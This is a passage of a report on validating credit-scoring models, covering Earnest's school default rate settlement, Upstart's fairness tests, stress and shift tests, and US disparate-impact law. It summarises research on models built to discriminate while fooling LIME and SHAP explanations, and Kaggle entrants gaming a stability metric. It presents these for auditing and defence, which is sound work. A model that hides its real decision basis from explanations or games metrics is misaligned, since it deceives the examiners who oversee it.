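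If done properly, such a test before May 2025 could have shown how often a rise of 0.2 reversed within a few months and how many loans Upstart would have lost each time. A simpler test could have measured the noise. Upstart could have randomly reassigned a few months of past payments among those months, removing any real change in risk, and then recalibrated the model to each month in turn. Any change in approvals would then have been due to noise. The results would have helped Upstart decide how large a signal must be before the model responds to it, though they would not have shown whether the signals of July 2025 were false.

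Back-tests would have been less useful in 2020 and 2021. Upstart had never lent through a recession before 2020, so it would have needed credit-bureau records from 2008 and 2009, which lack many of the inputs its model uses. Tests on those records would also have suggested that defaults rise with unemployment, as they did in 2008. In 2020, defaults on Upstart's loans fell even though unemployment rose, because the government sent people money.

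A stress test in early 2021 would have been more useful. Upstart could have compared pre-pandemic and pandemic borrowers with the same records, treated the difference as the effect of relief, and calculated its losses if relief ended. In the earlier example, this would have raised the prediction from 60 defaults to 100. The remaining 30 defaults came from rising prices, which a comparison with 2019 would not have revealed.

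Even a long record contains few turning points. If a model had responded correctly to all four turning points in its history, its true success rate could still be as low as 47%, because a model with that rate would get four in a row right about one time in 20. If the developer tuned the speed of the model's response to fit those four, they are even weaker evidence of how it will respond to a fifth.

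Back-tests also leave out the applicants a lender rejected. If Upstart had lent at the old rates to a small random sample of the people its model rejected in the third quarter of 2025, it could now check whether the tightening was justified.

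## School default rates in Earnest's lending model

Earnest, a US company that mainly makes private student loans, used to score some applicants partly on how often other people from their college had defaulted, which can act as a proxy for race. In July 2025 it agreed to pay Massachusetts $2.5 million to settle allegations about this and other lending practices.

### What Earnest did and what the state alleged

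Earnest began refinancing student loans in 2015. According to the Massachusetts Attorney General's settlement document, the *Assurance of Discontinuance*, Earnest's refinancing model was a scorecard whose inputs and weights people had chosen because they expected them to predict default. One input was the Cohort Default Rate (CDR), which the US Department of Education publishes to show how often each college's former students default. Until 13 September 2017, Earnest converted this rate into points that counted towards the applicant's score, and a higher score meant a better interest rate.

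If two nurses had the same income, debts and payment record, but one attended a college with a CDR of 5% and the other a college with a CDR of 15%, the second would get fewer points and might pay more for her loan, and nothing she had done since college could change that. The published rate also includes dropouts, who default more often than graduates, whereas most people who refinance have finished their degrees and found jobs.

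The Massachusetts Attorney General alleged that the CDR points made Black and Hispanic applicants more likely than White applicants to fare worse in approvals and loan terms. The settlement contains no figures for the difference. Its term for this is "disparate impact", which in law means that a neutral rule burdens a protected group more than others. Such a rule can be unlawful if the lender has no good business reason for it, or if a less harmful rule would serve the same purpose. The state alleged that every use of the CDR violated the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA), the main US law against discrimination in lending.

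The state also alleged that Earnest had not tested its models or certain individual inputs for disparate impact. Company policy required staff to certify that each new lending criterion complied with its fair lending rules, but the compliance officer never received a certificate. Until 2018, underwriters could override the model, and there was no written policy on how to do so. Earnest allegedly designed a later model, for new student loans, at least partly to replicate its refinancing decisions. Replicating past decisions can carry an old input's influence into a model that no longer uses that input.

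Earnest denied the allegations, and no court ruled on them. In a March 2020 letter to US senators, Earnest wrote that its compliance team used "transactional testing" to look for discrimination, including in human credit decisions. But the state alleged in the settlement that Earnest did no such testing of its human decisions. The two statements may refer to different years, since the settlement gives no dates for the alleged lack of testing.

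The state alleged that using the CDR was itself unlawful. Metrey (2025), in the law-firm commentary *No AI Law?*, therefore reads the CDR claim too narrowly, as a complaint about missing tests and not about the use of public data. A test would have given Earnest the chance to drop the input sooner, but it would not have made the input lawful.

Under the settlement, Earnest must test its models for fair lending every year, and whenever it updates a model or an employee raises a credible complaint. It must keep an inventory of its models and their training data. It must also store each application's inputs, prediction and outcome, which would let someone rerun old decisions under a different model. Earnest may no longer use the CDR or a college's rank in any model. It also had to abandon a rule that, until June 2023, automatically refused non-citizens without a green card. After an initial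 compliance report, it must report to the state every year for three years.

### The Senate review and Upstart's reply

Regulators had warned about the CDR before Earnest used it. The CFPB reported in 2012 that the rate could raise costs for minority students, according to the U.S. Senate's *Use of Educational Data to Make Credit Determinations*, a review based on a 2020 inquiry by five senators. In 2014 the FDIC took action against Sallie Mae Bank and Navient for using the rate to price student loans.

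The review mainly criticised Upstart, which sorted colleges into eight groups by the average test scores of their incoming students. The Student Borrower Protection Center, an advocacy group, had found that Upstart would charge a graduate of Howard University, a historically Black university, $3,499 more over a five-year loan than a similar graduate of New York University. The review argued that test-score groups had the same fault as the CDR, because both judge an applicant by the other students at her college. It also criticised Climb Credit, which used the expected income from an applicant's course and had run no tests for disparate impact.

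Upstart replied with two tests, using race estimated from applicants' names and addresses. In the first, its model approved 46% more Black applicants and 46% more White applicants in 2019 than a simpler model built only on traditional credit data. The U.S. Senate review objected that Upstart should have compared Black applicants with similar White applicants. If, hypothetically, the simpler model approved 30% of White applicants and 15% of Black applicants, raising both rates by 46% would give 43.8% and 21.9%. Upstart's model would pass the first test, but White applicants would still be twice as likely to get a loan.

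Upstart's other test compared predicted defaults with actual ones. At the same predicted risk, Black and Hispanic borrowers defaulted about as often as others or slightly more, so the model did not overstate their risk on average. This is good evidence against one kind of bias, but a model can get the average right while relying on a crude input. Suppose 50 Black graduates of one college have a 4% risk of default and another 50 have a 12% risk. A model that gives all 100 a risk of 8% passes the test, although the safer 50 pay too much. The test also covers only people who received loans.

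Upstart also made a stronger argument, that grouping colleges by test scores separated its applicants by race less than FICO scores, which nearly every lender uses. Among its 2019 applicants, the estimated Black share was 18% in the lowest group of colleges and 11% in the highest, compared with 25% in the lowest FICO band and 8% in the highest. These figures don't show the effect of adding the college group to a model that already includes FICO. Upstart could have shown that by running its model with and without education data and comparing the results by race.

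The best argument for using education data is that without it, a lender may rely more on credit scores and refuse recent graduates, who have short credit histories. The record of earlier graduates may help predict whether a recent graduate's income will last. Earnest could have made the same argument for the cohort default rate (CDR), but it would have needed evidence from its own loans, and the state alleged that Earnest had no firm procedure for checking whether its chosen inputs predicted default.

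Earnest's figures for the senators also show that comparing colleges reveals little. From April 2019 to January 2020, after it dropped the CDR, Earnest approved 64.2% of refinancing applicants from colleges with many minority students and 73.5% of those from other colleges. It attributed the gap to income and credit records. Since the overall approval rate was 73.4%, the colleges with many minority students supplied only about (73.5 − 73.4)/(73.5 − 64.2) = 1% of applications. Most of Earnest's Black and Hispanic applicants had probably attended other colleges, so the comparison does not measure their approval rate.

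### False patterns, proxies and leaks

People often use "spurious" for any input they distrust, but an input can be suspect for quite different reasons.

| Problem | Example | Will it predict default next year? | Useful question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation that will not last | A branch whose loan officer used to screen applicants in person | Probably not | Why did the link exist? |
| Proxy for a protected trait | A college attended mostly by Black students | Possibly, and quite well | Whom does the input disadvantage? |
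| Leak | A debt-collection code added after default | No, because it is blank when someone applies | When was the value recorded? |

The state alleged that the CDR had the effect of a proxy, burdening Black and Hispanic applicants more heavily. Under disparate-impact law, it did not have to show that Earnest intended this. The state did not allege that the CDR's link with default was false. Nor was the CDR a leak, which is a variable that reveals the outcome and so makes a model perform well in development but poorly once the lender uses it. The government publishes the CDR before the applicant applies, and it mostly reflects what other people did.

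These problems can overlap. The CDR might have predicted default in 2016 but become useless a few years later. Borrowers could not default on federal loans during the payment pause, so the rates for students who left college around 2020 would have fallen at every college. A scorecard with fixed points would then have rated every college as safe.

### Refitting without the input

The most direct check is to remove the school default rate, refit the model on the same loans, and compare accuracy and approval rates. Suppose a lender has 1,000 applicants, 190 of them Black, and knows how each would repay. Its model uses income and the default rate of the applicant's college. The lender also considers replacing that rate with the applicant's own record of late student-loan payments. The table splits the same applicants both ways.

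| Income and risk on the other input | Applicants | Split by college: Black applicants / defaults | Split by own record: Black applicants / defaults |
|---|---|---|---|
| High income, lower risk | 400 | 40 / 8 | 60 / 8 |
| High income, higher risk | 100 | 40 / 6 | 20 / 6 |
| Low income, lower risk | 300 | 30 / 15 | 60 / 16 |
| Low income, higher risk | 200 | 80 / 20 | 50 / 19 |

Each model predicts the default rate of every group exactly, and the lender approves anyone with a PD of up to 5.5%.

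| Model | AUC | Approved | Defaults among approved | Black approval rate | Other applicants' approval rate | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income and college | 0.67 | 700 | 23 | 37% | 78% | 0.47 |
| Income only | 0.61 | 500 | 14 | 42% | 52% | 0.81 |
| Income and own record | 0.66 | 700 | 24 | 63% | 72% | 0.88 |

Dropping the college rate lowers the AUC from 0.67 to 0.61. A lender that looked only at the ratio of approval rates would see a large improvement and miss that only ten more Black applicants get loans, while 210 fewer applicants of other races do.

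Removing the college default rate from a real model with hundreds of inputs might hardly lower the AUC, because the applicant's address, degree and debts could together supply much of the same information. If the AUC falls only slightly, the lender can do without the input, but the model may still treat applicants much as before. The lender therefore needs to compare approvals by race as well as accuracy.

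### Stability, constraints and random seeds

To find a correlation that will not last, a lender can fit the model separately to each year and each region and see whether the input's effect changes. Small samples make this difficult. Say a young lender has made 2,000 loans, half of them to people from colleges with high default rates. In that half 30 borrowers default, compared with 20 in the other half, so the ratio of the odds of default is

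(30/970) / (20/980) = 1.52.

The 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.85 to 2.7, so the lender can't be sure that the college matters at all. If it splits the loans evenly over four years, the yearly estimates would range from roughly 0.5 to 4.8 even with a constant effect.

Large lenders can measure the effect better, but they still have to interpret it. There are sound reasons for a small deposit to affect mortgage defaults, yet Kiefer and Mayock found that its effect shrank greatly between 2007 and 2016. Conversely, an input that stands in for race can pass the stability check every year, because its effect will be steady if Black graduates have less family wealth to fall back on in every year and region. The check is therefore of little use against the problem that Massachusetts alleged.

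A monotonic constraint forces a model's prediction to move in only one direction as an input rises. For the CDR, a lender could require that the predicted PD never falls as the college's rate rises, for otherwise identical applicants. Without the constraint, a flexible model might rate colleges at 14% as safer than colleges at 10% because a few borrowers happened to repay. The lender fits the model with and without the constraint and compares accuracy. If accuracy is the same, the reversals were probably noise. If the constraint sharply reduces accuracy, the input may be a leak or may interact with another input, and the lender should find out which. This test would not have flagged the CDR, because it doesn't catch proxies that work in the expected direction.

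Another check is to refit the model with different random seeds, numbers that set things like its starting weights and the order in which it processes the data. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, trained models that differed only in their seed. The models did about equally well on ordinary test data but diverged under conditions the test data did not cover, such as eye scans from a different type of camera. The researchers call this underspecification because the training data and the usual accuracy test do not determine which of many models is right.

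A lender could refit its model with 20 different random seeds and find that every version has an AUC of about 0.75, while one applicant's probability of default (PD) ranges from 6% to 13%. If the cut-off is 10%, whether she gets the loan depends on the seed. The lender can then raise her college's default rate in each version and keep her other data the same. If her PD rises sharply in some versions and doesn't change in others, the data do not establish that the college matters, and the lender can choose a version that ignores it without losing measured accuracy.

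If all 20 versions rely on the college, that shows only that the pattern is strong in the training data. A flaw in the data will appear in every version. A standard logistic regression also gives the same answer whatever the seed, and a scorecard with hand-picked weights like Earnest's involves no random fitting. The lender would instead have to refit on different random samples of its loans.

### What explanations can show

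SHAP is a popular method for explaining a single prediction. It measures how much the prediction changes when each input becomes known, and averages over every order in which the inputs could become known. In the example, the average PD is 4.9%. An applicant with a low income from a college with a high default rate has a PD of 10%. People with low incomes have an average PD of 7%, and people from such colleges have one of 8.7%. Her college's share of the difference is

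½ × [(8.7 − 4.9) + (10 − 7)] = 3.4 percentage points,

and her income's share is the remaining 1.7. (This version uses averages among real applicants; others change each input independently and give slightly different shares.) A validator who expected income to matter most would now have a reason to ask about the college.

The 3.4 points describe what this model does. They don't show whether the college affects repayment, whether the link will last or whom it disadvantages. When two inputs carry the same information, SHAP may split the attribution between them, so that neither looks important. Ten weak proxies could each have a small share but a large effect when combined.

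A developer can also design a model so that its explanations mislead. SHAP, in a commonly used form, and the related method LIME explain a model by testing it on artificial records. *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2020) describes models built to exploit this by discriminating on real records but not on artificial ones. On a set of German loan records, the model based its real decisions on gender, but the explanations often pointed to a harmless input. LIME was easier to fool than SHAP. An examiner who suspects this should look at the model's decisions on real applications, grouped by the protected trait, and not rely on the lender's explanations.

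A lender's explanations can be wrong even when no one intends to deceive. US lenders must notify rejected applicants of the specific reasons for rejection. The Massachusetts Attorney General alleged that Earnest's employees picked these reasons from a menu that at times left out some of the education inputs, and that they chose another reason when the real one was missing. Anyone who studied only those notices would have been unlikely to discover that the model used the CDR. The settlement requires a way to check that every reason on every notice is accurate.

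### Searching for a less discriminatory model

A lender can also look for a model that predicts nearly as well and disadvantages fewer people. It trains many candidates with different inputs and weights, then measures each one's accuracy and its approval rates by group. In the example, replacing the college rate with the applicant's own payment record adds one expected default among 700 loans and raises the Black approval rate from 37% to 63%. One default is far smaller than the ordinary variation from year to year, so the lender could not tell from its results which model was more accurate.

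Such alternatives exist. MeasureOne, a data company that answered the senators, sold lenders a score based on a student's grades and course credits. MeasureOne left out the student's college and subject because it thought they could create a disparate impact. In a 2020 application to the CFPB, Upstart listed the risk that a less discriminatory alternative could reasonably meet its business needs.

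A search covers only the models the lender tries, so a failed search doesn't prove that no better model exists. When a search succeeds, the result may be partly luck. If a lender tries 1,000 models and picks the one with the best approval ratio, that ratio will usually look worse on new applicants, so the lender should check the chosen model on data not used in the search. Most lenders also have to estimate applicants' race, as Upstart did, and errors in those estimates can make the racial gap in approvals harder to measure. How much accuracy a lender must give up for a smaller gap is a legal question, and US law on it changed in 2026.

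### US law on disparate impact in November 2026

On 22 April 2026 the CFPB removed disparate impact from Regulation B, which implements ECOA, and stated that the act does not recognise liability for it (CFPB, *12 CFR Part 1002*). The change took effect on 21 July. It is still illegal for a lender to use a neutral input as a proxy to deliberately favour or disadvantage a protected group (National Law Review, *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards*). In August, Berry (2026) reported that the Federal Trade Commission had also ended its disparate impact enforcement (*FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*). A federal case against a lender that used the CDR without such intent is therefore very unlikely at present.

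Two lawsuits seek to overturn the rule. Fair-housing groups and two analytics firms sued in Washington, D.C. in May but did not ask the court to suspend the rule during the case, according to Mondaq's *Lawsuit Challenging CFPB's Revised ECOA Rule Moves Forward*. The last brief is due on 12 January 2027. According to the same article, the case will probably reach the Supreme Court, where the CFPB's reading may well prevail because ECOA lacks the wording that usually supports disparate-impact claims. On 12 November, Perera (2026) reported in *CFPB Says Anti-Bias Rule Rollback Tracks Fair Lending Law* that the CFPB had urged the judge to uphold the rule. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association filed the other suit on 29 October, according to Rouzer's (2026) announcement for the plaintiffs' lawyers, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*.

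Even if a court strikes down the rule, lenders may not be liable for what they did while it was in force, because ECOA protects anyone who acted in good faith and in conformity with an official rule later found invalid. The National Law Review's *ECOA's Safe Harbor* argues that this protection would probably cover disparate-impact claims, but notes that it is unclear what conforming to the new rule means, since the rule gives lenders no instructions to follow.

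Mortgage lenders gain less from the change, because the Fair Housing Act still allows disparate-impact claims over loans secured on homes. The change matters most for credit outside that law, such as credit cards and personal loans, according to Mondaq's *CFPB's Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement*. The same is true of student loans not secured on a home.

State law still applies to those loans. The Massachusetts Attorney General's *Multistate Guidance on Antidiscrimination Protections* sets out the position of Massachusetts and 13 other states that unjustified disparate impacts remain illegal. The claim against Earnest rested partly on ECOA, and that part of a similar claim over new loans would be weaker while the CFPB's rule stands. But Massachusetts also alleged that using the CDR was unfair under its own consumer protection law, which the CFPB cannot change.

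Some states now go further. From 1 January 2027, a lender in Illinois whose criteria have a discriminatory effect must show that it could not achieve its purpose with a less discriminatory alternative, according to the National Law Review's *Illinois Enacts Disparate Impact Standard for Credit Decisions*. A lender that used college default rates in the worked example would struggle to show this, because the applicant's own payment record works almost as well. Mondaq's *New Jersey Issues Disparate Impact Regulations* explains that a lender in New Jersey may have to adopt an alternative even if it is less efficient or more costly, so a few extra defaults might not justify rejecting it.

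## Stress tests before a credit model is released

Fair-lending tests compare a model's results across groups of applicants, but before release a lender also needs to know where the model's predictions are wrong and how fast they get worse when the data change. PiML is a free toolkit for such tests, designed partly for validation work in banks. *PiML Toolbox for Interpretable Machine Learning Model Development and Diagnostics* (Sudjianto, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reports that several financial institutions have adopted the toolkit since its launch in May 2022. PiML's diagnostic tests don't require access to a model's internals, so a lender can also run them on a model it bought.

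An invented portfolio illustrates the main tests. A lender has built a credit model and kept 2,000 loans out of the data used to fit it. Each loan was for $10,000, and its outcome is known. "Lower income" means below $40,000, and a "new job" means one held for less than two years.

| Group | Loans | PD | Predicted defaults | Observed defaults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher income, settled job | 1,000 | 2% | 20 | 17 |
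| Higher income, new job | 300 | 4% | 12 | 9 |
| Lower income, settled job | 500 | 5% | 25 | 21 |
| Lower income, new job | 200 | 10% | 20 | 34 |
| All | 2,000 | 3.85% | 77 | 81 |

### Weak segments

The totals look fine, and the AUC is 0.725. PiML's search for weak segments groups the loans by one input at a time, then by two, and reports the groups with the largest errors. The model predicted 45 defaults among lower-income borrowers, but there were 55. It predicted 32 among borrowers with new jobs, but there were 43. Among borrowers with both features, it predicted 20 and there were 34, which is 70% more than predicted. The model underestimates the risk of a low income combined with a new job.

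If the true rate in that slice were 10%, 200 loans would produce 34 or more defaults about once in 650 tries. But a search looks at many slices, and among 100 separate slices of this size, at least one would look this bad by chance about one time in seven. The lender should therefore check any slice it finds against loans that the search did not use.

PiML also compares each slice's error in the training data with its error in the held-out loans. If the slice defaulted at 10% in the training data and 17% in the held-out loans, the model may fit the training data too closely. If it defaulted at 17% in both, the model is too simple to represent the combination, and the developers can add that combination as an input.

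### Noise and unusual borrowers

The robustness test adds random noise to the inputs and measures how much worse the model performs. Suppose the testers change each recorded income by up to 10%, which moves a tenth of the borrowers in every group across the $40,000 line. If those who move default as often as the rest of their group, AUC falls from 0.725 to 0.698. If half as many move, it falls to 0.712. At a cut-off of 8%, the larger noise changes 50 of the 2,000 decisions, with 30 people losing an approval and 20 gaining one.

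The result is most useful for comparing models. A second model might have an AUC of 0.735 on clean data and 0.66 with the same noise added. The first model would be the better choice unless the lender's income data were very accurate.

Random noise simulates rounding and typing errors reasonably well, but not an applicant who overstates her income by just enough to pass, or a data feed with the same error in every file.

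PiML's resilience test measures a model's performance on data unlike its training sample. Testers could pick the borrowers with the most unusual inputs, or the loans where the model made its largest errors. The second method is misleading for default models because the largest errors occur on borrowers who looked safe but defaulted, and every model does badly on them. A fairer way to choose the loans is to train a second model to predict, from the inputs alone, which ones will have large errors.

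Testers can also reweight the loans to match a population the lender expects. Suppose the lender plans to advertise to people who have just changed jobs, which would raise their share of loans from 25% to 50%. Counting each new-job loan twice and each settled-job loan as two-thirds of a loan gives 94 predicted defaults and 111 observed ones. The shortfall grows from four defaults to 17 because the plan doubles the share of new-job loans, where the model underpredicts defaults. At a loss of 60% per default, those 17 cost about $100,000.

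### Prediction intervals

PiML estimates the uncertainty of predictions with split conformal prediction, which uses a model's past errors to calculate a range for the next prediction. The range is more useful for predicting an amount, such as the share of the balance that the lender loses when a loan defaults, than for predicting whether one borrower will default, where it adds little because there are only two possible outcomes.

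Suppose a lender has set aside 99 defaulted loans. The lender calculates the model's absolute error on each one and sorts the errors from smallest to largest. For a 90% interval, it takes the 90th error, since (99 + 1) × 0.9 = 90. If that error is 25 percentage points and the model predicts a loss of 60%, the interval runs from 35% to 85%.

The interval's width can reveal groups for which the model's predictions are imprecise. If the same calculation gives 35 points for the lower-income, new-job group, the interval runs from 25% to 95%, and the lender has a reason to set that group's rates more cautiously or lend it less. However, the 90% holds only if future loans come from the same population as the 99. In a recession, house and car prices may fall and losses may exceed the range far more often than one time in ten, even if the interval is narrow.

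### Later loans and bad economies

After the search, the developers raise the weak segment's PD to 17%, which increases the model's predicted defaults from 77 to 91. They then run an out-of-time test on 2,000 loans from the following year with the same mix of borrowers. Of these loans, 90 default, including 31 in the weak segment. The correction has worked, provided that nobody looked at those loans while choosing it.

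The next year was an ordinary one, so the lender also needs an economic scenario. It should combine a population shift with concept drift, because a recession brings both. In this scenario, a fifth of the settled borrowers have had to change jobs:

| | Defaults |
|---|---|
| Repaired model, ordinary year | 91 |
| Repaired model, recession applicants | 107 |
| Recession applicants, if every group's default rate is also half as high again | 160 |

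The model responds automatically to the first change but cannot respond to the second. A lender that priced its loans for 107 defaults but had 160 would lose about $320,000 more than planned. If it had planned a profit of 2%, or $400,000, it would lose most of that profit.

A 50% rise is a guess, and not a severe one. Subprime mortgages made in 2006 defaulted more than four times as often as the older model predicted. The lender can instead calculate how many unexpected defaults would wipe out its profit. Each default costs $6,000, so it would take 67, which would put the default rate 62% above the prediction. Managers can then debate whether that is plausible.

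A stress scenario contains only the changes that someone thought of. A lender that based its scenarios on past recessions would not have tested for pandemic relief or the student-loan pause.

Giving a model economic data as inputs, which developers sometimes do to avoid the problem, can make it rank loans less accurately in a downturn. In *Learned Monotone Recurrent Features in Governed Credit Scoring*, Tan (2026) trained mortgage models on boom years and tested them on crisis loans, whose default rate was about seven times as high. The models ranked the crisis loans worse when two public economic series were added as ordinary inputs, probably because a boom contains few examples of a bad economy, so a flexible model can fit coincidences as if they were real effects.

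The same two series helped when Tan used them to control how the model summarised each borrower's history. One of its summaries is a running average,

e_t = α × e_(t−1) + g(x_t),

where x_t is this month's exposure, such as the amount overdue, and g is a function that never falls as x_t rises. With α = 0.9, a missed payment keeps 28% of its weight after a year; with α = 0.8, it keeps 7%. Tan let the economy alter that rate of decay, along with the thresholds and the weight given to severe arrears. The AUC on crisis loans rose by 0.015 to 0.021 for Fannie Mae mortgages, and by 0.006 to 0.013 in a planned repeat on Freddie Mac mortgages.

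These gains are small. On pandemic loans, the gain for Fannie Mae was only a quarter to a third as large, and one of the two comparisons for Freddie Mac showed no clear gain. Still, the study is a good reason not to assume that a model can handle a recession just because its inputs include an unemployment rate.

### The Home Credit competition

In 2024 the consumer lender Home Credit ran a contest on Kaggle, a website for data-science competitions, to find default models that stay accurate over time. Its data had about 1.5 million rows, according to Ali Medina and Kwong, in *Home Credit Risk Stability II*, and slides from the Erdős Institute put the default rate at about 3.14%. The organisers calculated a model's Gini for each week of the test period, fitted a straight line to the results, and scored the model as

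score = mean Gini + 88 × min(0, a) − 0.5 × s,

where a is the slope of the line per week and s is the standard deviation of the weekly Ginis around it. A falling line costs points, but a rising one earns none.

| | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 | Week 4 | Week 5 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.602 | 0.600 | 0.601 | 0.598 | 0.599 | 0.529 |
| Model B | 0.530 | 0.530 | 0.530 | 0.530 | 0.530 | 0.530 |
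| Model A, made worse in weeks 1–3 | 0.598 | 0.598 | 0.598 | 0.598 | 0.599 | 0.598 |

Model A has a mean of 0.600, a slope of −0.0008 and a standard deviation of 0.0008, so its score is 0.600 − 0.0704 − 0.0004 = 0.529. It scores lower than Model B even though it ranks borrowers much better in every week.

Multiplying the slope a by 88 makes the metric very sensitive to noise when the test period is short. The fitted line passes through the mean Gini in the middle of the test period, so for a declining model, the mean plus 88a is the line's value 88 weeks later. A five-week test can therefore turn a tiny decline into a large penalty. If each weekly Gini has a random error of 0.02, the term 88a has a typical error of 0.56 over five weeks, but only 0.017 over 50. A metric like this requires a long test period.

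The third row shows the loophole. Making the model slightly worse in the early weeks removes the decline and raises the score by 0.07. *Kaggle Home Credit 暂停评测 & 评分讨论* (Coggle数据科学, 2024), a Chinese article on the dispute, describes this way of gaming the metric. *Creating a predictive models to assess the risk of mortgage clients* (Weights & Biases), one entrant's account, reports that competitors adjusted their scores on the test data to cancel the trend penalty. Neither account shows how much this affected the final ranking.

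The organisers replied that they would change the test data to resemble real use, in which a model sees only the past. They expected this to take two weeks, extended the contest, and warned that they probably could not rescore earlier entries. They also asked for new formulas. One entrant proposed the mean Gini minus 0.9 times its standard deviation, which gives Model A 0.599 before the manipulation and 0.598 after it, so the manipulation no longer raises the score. However, this formula penalises a model that improves over time as much as one that declines.

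A lender could use weekly testing without the single score. The weekly figures alone show that Model A is better than Model B. The lender would have to check calibration separately, because Gini doesn't measure it.

The contest data helped expose one fragile design. When Tan left out the economic series, the learned summaries of borrowers' histories made the models less stable in the later weeks.

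### What shift benchmarks found

*Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (Gardner, Popović and Schmidt, 2023) is the largest comparison of models under shift that includes a credit task. It covers 19 methods and 15 prediction tasks. For each task, the researchers trained models on some groups, such as certain regions or schools, then tested them on both those groups and others from which the methods had received no data.

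In the credit task, models predicted whether people would repay a home-equity line of credit, and the groups differed in a third party's estimate of their risk. The best standard model was 22.6 percentage points less accurate on the unfamiliar group, the second-largest drop among the 15 tasks. The standard error was 2.9 points, so the drop is clearly not due to chance. The drops in the other tasks ranged from 1.3 points for predicting income in other regions to 34.5 points for predicting students' answers at other schools. Gardner and colleagues chose only tasks with a significant drop, so these figures don't show how often shifts reduce accuracy.

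Across all tasks and methods, accuracy on familiar data had a correlation of 0.81 with accuracy on unfamiliar data. Some tasks are easier than others for every model, in both familiar and unfamiliar groups, and that alone would produce a high correlation. The correlation is therefore of limited use to a lender, who has one task and wants to know which of several models will hold up on unfamiliar data.

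Together, accuracy on familiar data and the change in the share of positive outcomes explained over 99% of the variation in accuracy on unfamiliar data. Part of this relationship is arithmetic, because accuracy depends on the mix of repayers and defaulters. If 20% of borrowers default, a model that correctly identifies 90% of repayers and 60% of defaulters has an accuracy of 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 60% = 84%. If half default, its accuracy is 75%, even though it still identifies the same percentage of each group.

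Methods described as robust did not do better overall, and none consistently beat ordinary gradient-boosted trees, the kind of model that many lenders already use. Some train a model for the worst case among populations close to the training data, and others try to equalise its errors across known groups. Several lost less accuracy on unfamiliar groups, but mainly because they were less accurate on familiar data. For example, a model that goes from 80% to 74% has a smaller drop than one that goes from 85% to 75%, but is less accurate on both. Methods designed for a change in the share of positive outcomes often reduced accuracy on both familiar and unfamiliar groups.

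Benchmark results differ on how often changes in P(Y|X) cause the drop in accuracy. Gardner and colleagues found no clear relation between the drop and their measure of change in P(Y|X). They tentatively suggested that changes in P(X) explain more of the drop that remains after accounting for changes in the share of positive outcomes. Jiashuo Liu, Tianyu Wang and colleagues introduced the WhyShift benchmark in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts* (2023). They compared more than 86,000 model configurations on five data sets and found that changes in P(Y|X) were the most common kind of shift. They also warned that earlier findings about which models perform well can fail to hold when P(Y|X) changes.

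Neither result is conclusive for lenders. WhyShift's data cover subjects such as income, taxi trips and road accidents, not loans, and TableShift's strongest predictor, the share of positive outcomes, can change under either a population shift or concept drift. WhyShift's most practical idea for a lender is to look for the groups in which P(Y|X) changed most, which is a weak-segment search across two periods. The lender can then collect more data on those groups or look for a missing input.

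Later work has focused on testing models across time. *TabReD* (2024) found 53 benchmark data sets that may have drifted over time, of which only 15 had the timestamps needed for an out-of-time test. It therefore assembled new data sets with timestamps from Kaggle contests and a large technology company. *Understanding the Limits of Deep Tabular Methods with Temporal Shift* (2025) compared ways of splitting those data by time. On the Home Credit task, one neural network's AUC had a standard deviation of 0.017 across runs, compared with 0.0005 for a common type of boosted tree, so a 0.01 advantage in a single run of that network would not be evidence that it was better.

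### An audit with thresholds fixed in advance

Someone who runs this many tests can usually find one that supports the answer they wanted. In *A Decision-Support Audit Protocol for Supervision Drift in Proxy-Labeled Credit-Risk Prediction* (September 2026), Shoeibi, Shabanpour and colleagues chose their tests, their thresholds and how they would interpret the results before they looked at them. "Proxy-labeled" means that the outcome the models predict, a recorded default, is only a stand-in for how creditworthy someone is. They trained three types of model on 134,804 LendingClub loans from 2013 and tested them on loans from 2016.

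| Question | Threshold | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Does the model still rank borrowers as well? | AUC falls by less than 0.02 | AUC rose by 0.007 to 0.017 |
| Would a model trained on 2016 loans rank them better? | Less than 0.02 better counts as small | 0.008 to 0.016 better |
| Do predicted default rates match observed ones? | An average gap above 5 points is poor | 7.1 to 8.1 points |
| Have the links between single inputs and default changed? | Up to 2 times random variation is low, 3 times or more is high | 2.5 times for numeric inputs |
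| Would the tests notice a known change? | The advantage of retraining grows by at least 0.05 | Only for the largest change, and only clearly for one type of model |

The models still ranked borrowers correctly but predicted too few defaults. The recorded default rate was 15.6% in 2013 and 23.3% in 2016. To test a simple correction, the researchers shifted every borrower's log-odds of default by the same amount, so that the average prediction matched the 2016 rate. For a model that predicted 15.6% on average, this shift would multiply each borrower's odds by about 1.6 and raise a PD of 10% to 15%. The average gap between predicted and observed rates fell to between 0.5 and 2.9 percentage points. This suggests that a lender should try recalibration before paying for a new model, although the correction used 2016 outcomes, which a lender would not have had when making those loans.

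The higher default rate may not be real, because the data leave out loans that borrowers were still repaying. Suppose 200 of 1,000 three-year loans will eventually default. After two years, 150 have defaulted, borrowers have repaid 350 early, and 500 are still open. Dropping the open loans gives a default rate of 150/500 = 30% instead of 20%. The public data lack the loan terms and the date of the snapshot, so Shoeibi and colleagues could not tell how much of the rise came from leaving out open loans. A lender could tell from its own records, and should compare only loans that have had the same time to default.

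The last row of the table shows the part of the protocol most worth copying. The researchers used a rule based on debt and credit score to alter the 2016 outcomes, then checked whether their tests detected the change. Altering 4.6% of the outcomes did not reach the threshold. Altering 9.2% reached it clearly for random forests but not for the other two types of model. The finding of little change in P(Y|X) therefore rules out only large changes.

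A lender can check its own tests in the same way. Suppose the true default rate of lower-income borrowers with new jobs in the portfolio of 2,000 loans had been 13% instead of 17%. The lender would have expected 26 defaults in that group, while the model predicted 20. Even if the model's prediction were correct, chance would produce at least 26 defaults about one time in ten, so the search would probably have missed the group, although the model had underestimated its risk by almost a quarter.

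## Adversarial tests of an overdraft-approval model

An adversarial test imitates a dishonest applicant by searching for altered data that would change the model's decision, whereas PiML adds random noise. In *Search-Based Adversarial Testing and Improvement of Constrained Credit Scoring Systems* (2020), Ghamizi, Cordy and colleagues ran such a test on a working system at BGL BNP Paribas, a bank in Luxembourg. They knew of no earlier test of this kind on a financial firm's own model.

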